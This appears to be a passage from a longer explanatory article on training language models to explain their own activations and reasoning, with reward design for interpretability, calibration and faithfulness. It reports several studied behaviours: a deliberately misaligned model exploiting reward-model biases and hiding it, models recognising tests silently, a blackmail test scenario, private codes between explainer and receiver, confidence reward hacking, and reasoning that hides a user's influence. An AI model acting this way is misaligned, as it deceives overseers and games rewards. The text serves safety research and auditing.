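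While a neuron's response to a word is one number, an activation is the vector of numbers, often thousands, that a network computes at one layer as it processes a word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train one model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. This is close to the contest proposals in which an auxiliary model had to guess the predictor's activations from a reporter's answers. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had sketched a similar system in 2023, and Slava Chalnev developed a closely related one independently.

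### Training the explainer and the receiver

Both models begin as copies of the target, the model whose activations the researchers want to understand. The explainer (the "activation verbalizer") takes an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The receiver (the "activation reconstructor") keeps the target's layers only up to the one the activation comes from. It reads the paragraphs and outputs a vector. The target stays frozen, and the researchers scale every activation to length 1.

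An untrained copy has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers start with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target's activation at the end of each. Then they ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read the same cut-off passage and list the four or five features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. Claude never sees the activation, so its list is a guess. They train the explainer to write Claude's list from the activation, and the receiver to produce the activation from the list.

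The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use Claude's lists. At each step, the explainer writes texts for a batch of activations, and the receiver tries to rebuild each activation from its text. The reward for a text is minus the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. In the versions for open models, the explainer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes those that score higher than the others more likely. The receiver learns to predict the real activations from the same texts. Within a step, the explainer's reward is computed with the receiver held fixed, but both change by the next step, so they adapt to each other.

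The researchers adjusted the explainer's reward in two ways. They added a penalty, measured by relative entropy, that keeps the explainer from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. They also took the logarithm of the error, because a few activations in early experiments produced huge errors. For any single activation, the logarithm doesn't change which text scores highest, but it still seems to affect the writing. In informal experiments without it, training was slower, but the texts were much clearer and more coherent at the same level of accuracy.

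### Squared error is a log score

The receiver outputs one vector, ĥ, but one can treat that vector as the centre of a probability forecast. Let the forecast be a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same fixed width σ in each of its d dimensions. If the real activation is h, the log score is

ln f(h) = −‖h − ĥ‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) ln(2πσ²).

The first term is the squared error times a negative constant, and the second doesn't depend on the text, so the text with the smallest squared error also has the highest log score.

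A receiver that has read nothing does best to guess the average activation, h̄, every time. The predictive gain over that baseline is

(‖h − h̄‖² − ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (2σ²).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a receiver that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. In other words, it is the average predictive gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Skill scores in meteorology have the same form and can distort a forecaster's incentives, but here the denominator is a fixed property of the activations, which no text can influence.

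The initial supervised training typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.7, the typical error is 55% as large as the error from guessing the average, compared with 81% at 0.35. FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

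### What a text earns when it is false

The Gaussian form also shows what kind of text the reward favours. Suppose the explainer writes the same text for many different activations, and let m be the average of those activations. For any guess a,

E‖h − a‖² = E‖h − m‖² + ‖m − a‖²,

so an ideal receiver guesses m. A text earns its reward by narrowing down which activations could have prompted it, and its meaning in English doesn't enter the calculation.

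Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that half the passages are about Korean history and half about Japanese history, and that this difference accounts for 60% of the variance in the activations. Whether the passage names a king accounts for another 5%, and whether the target has recognised the passage as a test accounts for 0.1%. The three are independent. With an ideal receiver that has learned the explainer's habits, the results are:

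| What the explainer writes | FVE |
|---|---|
| The same text every time | 0.000 |
| The correct country | 0.600 |
| A false claim that the passage names a certain king, always from the correct country | 0.600 |
| The correct country, and whether the passage names a king | 0.650 |
| The correct country, and whether the target has recognised a test | 0.601 |

The false claim about a king earns exactly as much as the true statement about the country, because the same passages prompt both.

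A real receiver starts out as a language model, so it initially takes the king's name literally. A false name probably lowers the explainer's reward at first, because the receiver includes details in its reconstruction that aren't in the original. But if the explainer keeps using the name for Korean history in general, the receiver learns to read it that way, and the penalty disappears. The private codes that worried the judges of the reporter contest could develop gradually in the same way.

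The reward for completeness depends on how much variance a fact accounts for, which may have little to do with how much the fact matters. In the table, mentioning the suspected test adds 0.001, so an explainer with limited space would score higher by describing almost anything else. The fixed-width Gaussian penalizes an error of a given size equally in every direction, even if the target's behaviour depends heavily on a direction in which activations hardly vary.

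### Editing a rhyme

The best evidence on whether the words mean what they seem to mean in practice comes from experiments that edit the text and observe the effect on the target. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explainer's text for the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this text. They ran the original and edited texts through the receiver, subtracted one resulting vector from the other, and added a scaled version of the difference to the target's activation at that point.

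With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, including one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of steering, didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

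A second experiment avoids the objection that adding "mouse" to the text simply made the target more likely to say "mouse". The target, Opus 4.6, was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. When a user then asked for an odd number, it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explainer's text, without adding the word "odd", and the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the receiver reads the words in their ordinary sense. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

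The researchers also tested directly for hidden messages. If the explainer were using word order or particular phrasings as a code, rewriting its texts should make reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but not the false king, because his name would still be there after paraphrase or translation.

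### Using the texts in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explainer's texts described the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the conversation suggested this. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This strongly supports the texts, because checking the training data could have shown that the guess was wrong.

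They also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The model learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. A language model acting as an auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

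The autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents, but its explainer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from them. Its texts might therefore reflect what it had already learned about the study as well as the activation it was given. An auditor may not care, since the text is useful either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the texts describe activations faithfully.

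The texts also depended on the layer. Those from an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. The texts helped auditors find the motive but did not significantly raise the number of odd habits the auditors found.

Safety testers especially want to know whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the explainer's texts suggested that Opus 4.6 had recognised an evaluation in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected, and it generally did. It rose when they pushed the target's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to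 fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

In a test that gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, reading the model's answers revealed its suspicion more often than reading the explainer's texts did. This is partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each long response. But even the texts for tokens right next to an openly stated suspicion didn't mention it. An explanation can evidently earn a good reward while leaving out something the model has just said.

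### False details, copied text and gibberish

For Opus 4.6, 64% of the explainer's claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about specific details. One explanation said that a passage referred to the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, but the passage was about Korean historical records and did not mention that work. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the passage, as one would expect if they help the receiver infer the theme.

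Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from an explanation one at a time and rebuilt the activation from what remained. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so true claims were rewarded more. Deleting a false but related claim also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims were rewarded too. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

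As training continued, FVE rose, but the explainer's rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat and its writing steadily got worse. The researchers think the flat rate makes it less likely that the reward encourages the explainer to make things up. It also shows that the reward did little to discourage this.

The texts did become more informative. Scores improved on all five tests where the researchers knew what the activation ought to contain, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus 4.6 explainer scored best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three Claude models, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more useful texts when the targets differ.

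The explainer sometimes copies sentences from the passage instead of describing the target's state. This is honest and useful to the receiver, but an auditor learns nothing from it that isn't in the passage. The explainer can't copy a whole passage, because its texts are under 500 tokens and the researchers trained it on activations from longer passages.

In some early runs without the supervised start, the texts degenerated into garble while FVE kept rising. The receiver could evidently still learn to decode them. The researchers have not seen this with the supervised start, though they think enough training would probably lead to it.

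### Starting from false descriptions

If the supervised stage keeps the texts readable, it may also determine whether they are true. Another team tested this by retraining the system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Anthropic's published code. They varied only what Claude wrote for the supervised stage. They used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000, and their unmodified version finished with an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

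First they added the same sentence, the Roman senator Cato's call for the destruction of Carthage, to all of Claude's descriptions. After the supervised stage, the explainer reliably repeated it. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, because a sentence that appears for every activation gives the receiver no information about any particular one. It also took up space that informative words could use, since the texts were limited to 150 tokens.

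Next they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into each description, so that it would be harder to remove. One description compared a list in the passage to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of texts mentioning Carthage was 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of the run, 2 of 1,000 texts mentioned it, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it. The reward can therefore remove irrelevant material even when it is mixed with relevant material, provided that shorter wording is enough for the reconstruction.

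In the third experiment, Claude had to write false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explainer's texts for 1,000 new passages into claims and grade each claim against its passage, with generous partial credit. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, because nobody knows for certain what is true of the activation.

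| Stage | Ordinary start: FVE | Ordinary start: plausible claims | False start: FVE | False start: plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 0.61 | 21% | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 7.6% | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false descriptions made reconstruction much worse at first. Reinforcement learning then improved it until the system rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of the claims in its descriptions were still implausible.

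The ordinary system's results are arguably more worrying, because nobody had told it to invent anything. Reinforcement learning raised its FVE by 0.09 and cut its share of plausible claims by almost two thirds. Its texts became less truthful as the reward went up, whereas in Anthropic's Claude systems the reward had only failed to reduce false claims.

### How false texts can rebuild an activation

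The team offers two possible reasons. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true fragments. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to say only false things. The last of an explainer's three paragraphs usually deals with those words. Earlier work had found that removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two makes almost no difference. To check, the team trained a system on the last paragraph alone. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 after 780 steps for the full version.

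If this is right, most of each text has almost no effect on the reward, so the explainer scores about the same whether the paragraphs before the last one are accurate or invented. Readers would probably be most interested in those paragraphs, though, because they discuss the passage's subject and direction, while the last one mainly repeats the passage's final word.

The other possible reason is that the false claims are informative. Claude invents different things about a textile workshop than about a catalogue of Beethoven's music, and the receiver could learn which inventions go with which kind of passage. The team compares this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up its teacher's favourite animal from the teacher's choice of numbers. If so, the false claims work like the king in the earlier example, except that the connection may be too subtle for a person to notice.

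Both reasons could be true at once. Deleting the false paragraphs from the finished system's texts would help tell them apart, since reconstruction should get much worse only if those paragraphs carry information. The result for the last paragraph favours the first reason, but it shows only that a system *can* do well without the other paragraphs. The system that started with false paragraphs may still have used them.

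The experiments used one small, rather old model and little data. The percentages probably don't carry over to larger models, since even the ordinary Qwen system was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus system was more truthful despite its lower FVE of 0.61, although different graders judged the two. The team says that if its results hold at larger scales, they cast doubt on the usefulness of the whole method. But one example is enough to establish the most important finding about the reward, that two systems can score almost the same even when one is about eleven times as truthful as the other.

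### Reading the texts in practice

Anthropic's researchers look for themes rather than relying on individual claims, give more weight to what recurs across several tokens, and try to confirm anything important by another method. Claims about the passage are easy to check by reading it, but the tool is meant to reveal what the target was internally representing, and claims about that are harder to check. The explainer may also add its own inferences to what the activation contains. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

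There is growing pressure to use such tools anyway. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help with safety soon. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. So far, autoencoders can do only part of this monitoring. By May 2026, Anthropic had used them in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

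## Reasoning text rewarded by the probability it gives to the right answer

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, is much easier to monitor than its activations. Developers can train this text with a form of predictive gain. The model writes some reasoning, reads it back, and assigns a probability to the right answer, so the same network is both the explainer and the receiver.

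Unlike the mechanic, the writer here has no evidence that the reader lacks, since both have seen the same prompt. The reasoning still helps a real network, which can do only a limited amount of computation per token, because writing out intermediate steps lets it do more before it answers. An ideal reader that had already drawn every conclusion the prompt supports would gain nothing from it.

### Thinking before the next word

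Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply this reward to ordinary documents. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, gives the model the text so far, x. The model writes a thought, c, and then predicts the next token, y. The thought earns

r(c) = ln p(y | x, c) − ln p̄(y | x).

Here p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of it that predicts without a thought. Write p* for the true probabilities of the next token. The cross-entropy of a forecast q is its expected log penalty, CE(p*, q) = −Σ p*(y) ln q(y). Averaging the reward over the tokens that might come next gives

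E[r(c)] = CE(p*, p̄(· | x)) − CE(p*, p(· | x, c)).

The expected reward is the fall in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy equals relative entropy plus a term that depends only on p*, so this is the same formula as for expected predictive gain. Like ordinary pretraining, the method doesn't need anyone to check answers, and it works on web pages as well as on mathematics problems.

After every training step, the copy's parameters φ move a thousandth of the way towards the current model's parameters θ:

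φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that if the copy were frozen, the model would drift too far from it and earn easy gains over an outdated copy. They also argue that if the copy kept up with the model exactly, the reward would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. Across the four update rates they tried, the average benchmark score ranged only from 38.8% to 39.5% and was highest at the rate above.

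The lag may not matter much in the published algorithm. The model writes 16 thoughts for each context, and training compares each thought's reward with the group's average. The no-thinking term is the same for all 16, so it cancels. In one of the researchers' illustrations, four thoughts earn −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. Training favours the last because it is 0.25 above the average, even though it is worse than not thinking. A baseline that added 10 to every reward would produce the same update. The researchers can therefore use the baseline to measure whether thinking helps, but it doesn't train the model to stop thinking when thinking doesn't help.

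The cancellation also removes the usual incentive to make the baseline worse, because a worse baseline gives no thought an advantage over the others in its group. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue instead that the baseline, a copy of the model, gets worse only if the model gets worse first, which lowers the reward. That argument isn't quite enough, because a model could become worse at predicting without a thought while staying good at predicting with one.

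### Better scores, and what the thoughts contain

This training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. For the larger Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Writing 16 thoughts takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also compared Qwen with a version trained on 35 times as much text using the same computing power. The version trained to think scored 43.4% and the other 38.0%, on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

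Later training would have supplied much of the 12-billion-parameter model's gain anyway. After both versions went through the same further training, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. For the small Qwen model, the lead after further training was 3.2 points.

The researchers read 50 of the thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant. One follows the words "The four winning classes will" in a news story about a school ornament competition. It reads as a note that the article is explaining the contest's logistics, that the next sentence will probably add a detail such as what the classes receive, and that the tone should stay neutral. This is a sensible note to make before guessing the next word, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches its probabilities. Including such a description would not in itself increase the reward.

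The reward doesn't tie the words to their usual meanings. The writer and the reader share all their parameters and change together, so a private code can develop more easily than it could between two separate models. A penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model lowered the average score by about 0.8 points, and the researchers left it out. The thoughts stayed readable in these runs, probably because the model began with ordinary English.

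### Probability or log-probability

When a question has a reference answer, developers can reward the reasoning by how probable it makes that answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, replaces the model's own answer in its response with the reference answer and measures the log-probability of the inserted words. It adds this measure because a right-or-wrong reward gives so little feedback.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares log-probability as a reward with plain probability and with the usual reward for a correct answer, using two models of about 3 billion parameters.

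Plain probability fails as a reward for long answers because the values are too small. Before training, the Llama model gave reference proofs a log-probability of about −1.29 nats per token, so a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². If one chain of thought makes every token 10% more likely than another does, the proof becomes about 190 million times more likely, and its log-probability rises by 19 nats. But its plain probability rises only to about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, which gives training almost no signal.

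Here are the results for Llama on MATH (problems with short answers) and on a collection of proofs. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference answers, and a perfect score is 1. The lengths include about five formatting tokens.

| Training | Correct on MATH | Perplexity, MATH | Reasoning tokens, MATH | Perplexity, proofs | Reasoning tokens, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 67.3 | 327 | 3.62 | 474 |
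| Right-or-wrong reward | 43% | 13.9 | 321 | – | – |
| Probability reward | 44% | 7.1 | 314 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability reward | 43% | 2.2 | 299 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitating the answers, without reasoning | 14% | 2.6 | 5 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, the three rewards produce about the same accuracy but very different forecasts. Plain probability is the improper rule from the weather example, and a right-or-wrong reward has the same flaw on average. *SanSi* (2026) points out that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. Models trained on the log score leave some probability on other plausible answers, which lowers accuracy when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. With sampling, Llama was right 35% of the time under the log score, compared with 41% under either of the other rewards. The 43% in the table comes from always taking the most likely token.

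### Why the reasoning gets shorter

Under the log-probability reward, the reasoning became shorter early in training on every dataset. Its length recovered on the mathematics problems with checkable answers, but on the proofs it fell to about nine tokens, most of them formatting, and stayed there. The model had in effect stopped reasoning before it answered, and it predicted the proofs exactly as well as a model trained only to imitate them.

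The early drop happened because writing less was the quickest way to raise the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained model predicted the right answer better straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, longer reasoning also tended to go with a lower log-probability for the right answer.

The researchers can't fully explain why the reasoning never came back. Penalising short reasoning kept it long but made the predictions worse. When they first trained the model to answer well with reasoning placed before the answer, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the predictions still only matched those of the model that didn't reason. One possibility is that a long answer gives the network enough room to work things out as it writes. Another is that useful long reasoning takes longer to learn. An earlier team that trained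 about ten times as long with a related reward did eventually beat plain imitation.

A nine-token thought doesn't necessarily conceal anything, since a reader still has the whole proof, but it shows how little this reward encourages completeness. Writing down a step adds no reward if the network can do it without writing it, even if a human reader needs to see it. A true step even lowers the reward if including it makes the network give the right answer a lower probability, as mentioning the oil leak did for the mechanic.

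### Whether the model uses what it writes

A model may also write a lot of reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. Suppose it has memorized the answer to a textbook problem and gives that answer 98% probability whatever it writes first. An honest "I have seen this before" then gets the same reward as an elegant derivation the model didn't use.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how often something like this happens under right-or-wrong rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks. To test whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and checked how much the probability of its final answer had changed. They also deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model. If the second model guessed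 the same answer whether or not it saw the question, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

Accuracy generally improved with training, but the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little. The model was small and the tasks were puzzles, so the proportions may not carry over to stronger models. But likelihood rewards also fail to check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, as the textbook example shows.

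Adding both measures to the reward raised them without reducing accuracy. The second measure is a simple case of rewarding a model when an outside observer can predict it. Neither measure tests for truth, so a false step would score well on both if the network relied on it and the second model could follow it.

### Adding a confidence score to a bonus for being right

Another approach has the model state its confidence as a number and scores that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty:

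correct: 1 − (1 − q)²
wrong: −q².

A bonus for accuracy and a proper scoring rule can work against each other, because the model's answer determines which event it is forecasting. The model can make the forecast easy by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

With the Brier score, this never pays. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the model honestly reports q = p. It expects

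p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p².

A likelier answer always earns more. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the model expects

p(1 + ln p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is 0 for a surely wrong answer and 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 for one with an even chance.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier score | Expected reward, log score |
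|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the log score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a better expected score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That confidence is accurate, so the report is honest in a narrow sense, but it leaves out the model's best guess.

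Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show which rewards prevent it. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Under a proper rule, a tiny change in q around p doesn't affect the expected reward, so as p increases, the expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). The reward for a right answer must therefore never be smaller than the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier version, the difference is 2p, which is never negative. For the log version, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below about 27%.

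A larger bonus for correct answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of 5, the break-even point falls from 65% to about 2%. Tan and colleagues also propose a hybrid that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It keeps the log score's severe penalty for confident mistakes, but a likelier answer always scores higher on average.

### Accurate confidence and uninformative reasons

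Damani and colleagues tested the log version on a guessing game with five options and very little evidence. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0%, against 34.4% with the Brier score. The model had been told in the prompt that it could do this, which may be why it learned to. This didn't happen on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log version and 62.1% with the Brier score. But Tan and colleagues report the problem on practical datasets, where models may give up accuracy on only some of the questions.

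The Brier version improved calibration, as its designers intended. On HotpotQA, accuracy was about the same as with a plain right-or-wrong reward (62.1% against 63.0%), while the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap fell less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

The written analysis contributed only a small part of this. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, the gap on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.37. They also trained separate models to judge from the written output whether an answer was right. The analysis helped the smaller judges, but a judge with 7 billion parameters did about as well on outputs from the ordinary model, which contained no analysis. The analysis therefore holds information that is useful to smaller judges, but this doesn't establish that the trained model's stated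 confidence came from the analysis.

On mathematics problems, the same reward cut the gap from 0.26 to 0.10, even though the analyses were generic and often didn't mention a specific step of the solution. To get more specific analyses, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. With this added step, the gap was only slightly smaller, at 0.08.

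## Models paid when observers can predict their behaviour

A model can give the right answer with the right confidence and still be hard to predict. Developers would like to use its explanations to predict what it will do with other inputs, and they can test directly whether this works. An observer reads the model's explanation of one answer, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The observer is the receiver and forecasts the model's own behaviour, so nobody needs to know the right answer to either question.

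Suppose a model reads about a 45-year-old patient, says he doesn't have heart disease, and explains that he is too young. The observer has to predict what the model will say about a patient who is identical except that he is 62. Someone who has read the explanation will probably expect a different answer. Over many such questions, researchers measure

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

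Accuracy here is the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts, whether or not those answers are right. It is a cruder measure than predictive gain under the log score, because an observer who is 51% sure of a prediction gets the same credit as one who is 99% sure. The model is therefore not penalised for explanations that make observers overconfident.

### Explanations that give away the answer

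In earlier work, the observer had to predict the answer that the explanation was about, so an explanation could score well if it contained that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question.

Simply banning leaks would rule out most good explanations. People's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The researchers therefore calculate the gain separately for leaking explanations and for the rest, and give the two groups equal weight:

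adjusted gain = ½ × (gain when the explanation leaks + gain when it doesn't).

Suppose 90% of a model's explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the others raise it from 60% to 62%. The plain gain is 31.7 points, and the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 18.5. The adjustment reduces the credit for leaks but doesn't remove it, because an explanation that only states the answer still raises accuracy within its own group. When Hase and colleagues trained an explainer together with an observer, they also penalised explanations that only restated the answer, and this improved the adjusted gain in some settings.

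Asking the observer to predict the model's answer to an altered question mostly prevents explanations from scoring well by giving away the answer. The observer sees the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so repeating it in the explanation doesn't improve the prediction.

### How much ordinary explanations help

Two studies from early 2026 measured explanations from models that nobody had trained for this purpose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. They paired each question with an altered one, which usually described another real case that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers for 18 others, on 7,000 pairs of questions.

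Every model's explanations raised observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. This normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of the predictive gain from explanations didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer lowered the normalised gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from an average of 30–36% for each family of models to 28–33%. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came from a plausible argument for the answer, which another capable model could supply. The rest suggests that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack.

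Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle made its first choice sound reasonable but left out whatever had decided it. The normalised gain was only 6% on the dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

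Some of the shortfall is noise, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard for anyone to predict. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, altered general-knowledge questions in seven ways to test how the choice of alteration affects the help that explanations give observers in predicting a model's answers. Language models generated three of the sets, and the other four followed rules from the study of conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weak language-model observer and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve because it already predicted more answers without them. No single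 way of altering questions gave the largest gain in every case, so a published gain partly depends on how the researchers chose their questions.

People benefited much less. For 28 volunteers predicting GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Under a log score, these explanations would probably have counted as harmful. For example, if the two confidence levels meant 65% and 90%, the volunteers' average score would have fallen by 0.24 nats even though they were right slightly more often.

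The volunteers' notes help explain this. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One volunteer saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Training the reasoning to pass the test

A developer can also use the observer's success as a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They mostly work with cues, which are remarks inserted into a question to sway the model, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The method has five steps:

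1. Make pairs of questions, one with a cue and one without.
2. Have the model reason and answer both.
3. Show an observer, which is another language model, the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer. The observer predicts the answer to the question without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. Where the reasoning fails, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it to say that the cue influenced the answer. Try up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly.
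5. Train the model towards the faithful texts and away from the unfaithful ones, then repeat from the second step.

In one case, a woman ate the last doughnut, although her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model noted the user's opinion, called the matter minor and answered no, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, said it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and still answered no. The observer could now tell that the model would have said yes without the user's remark.

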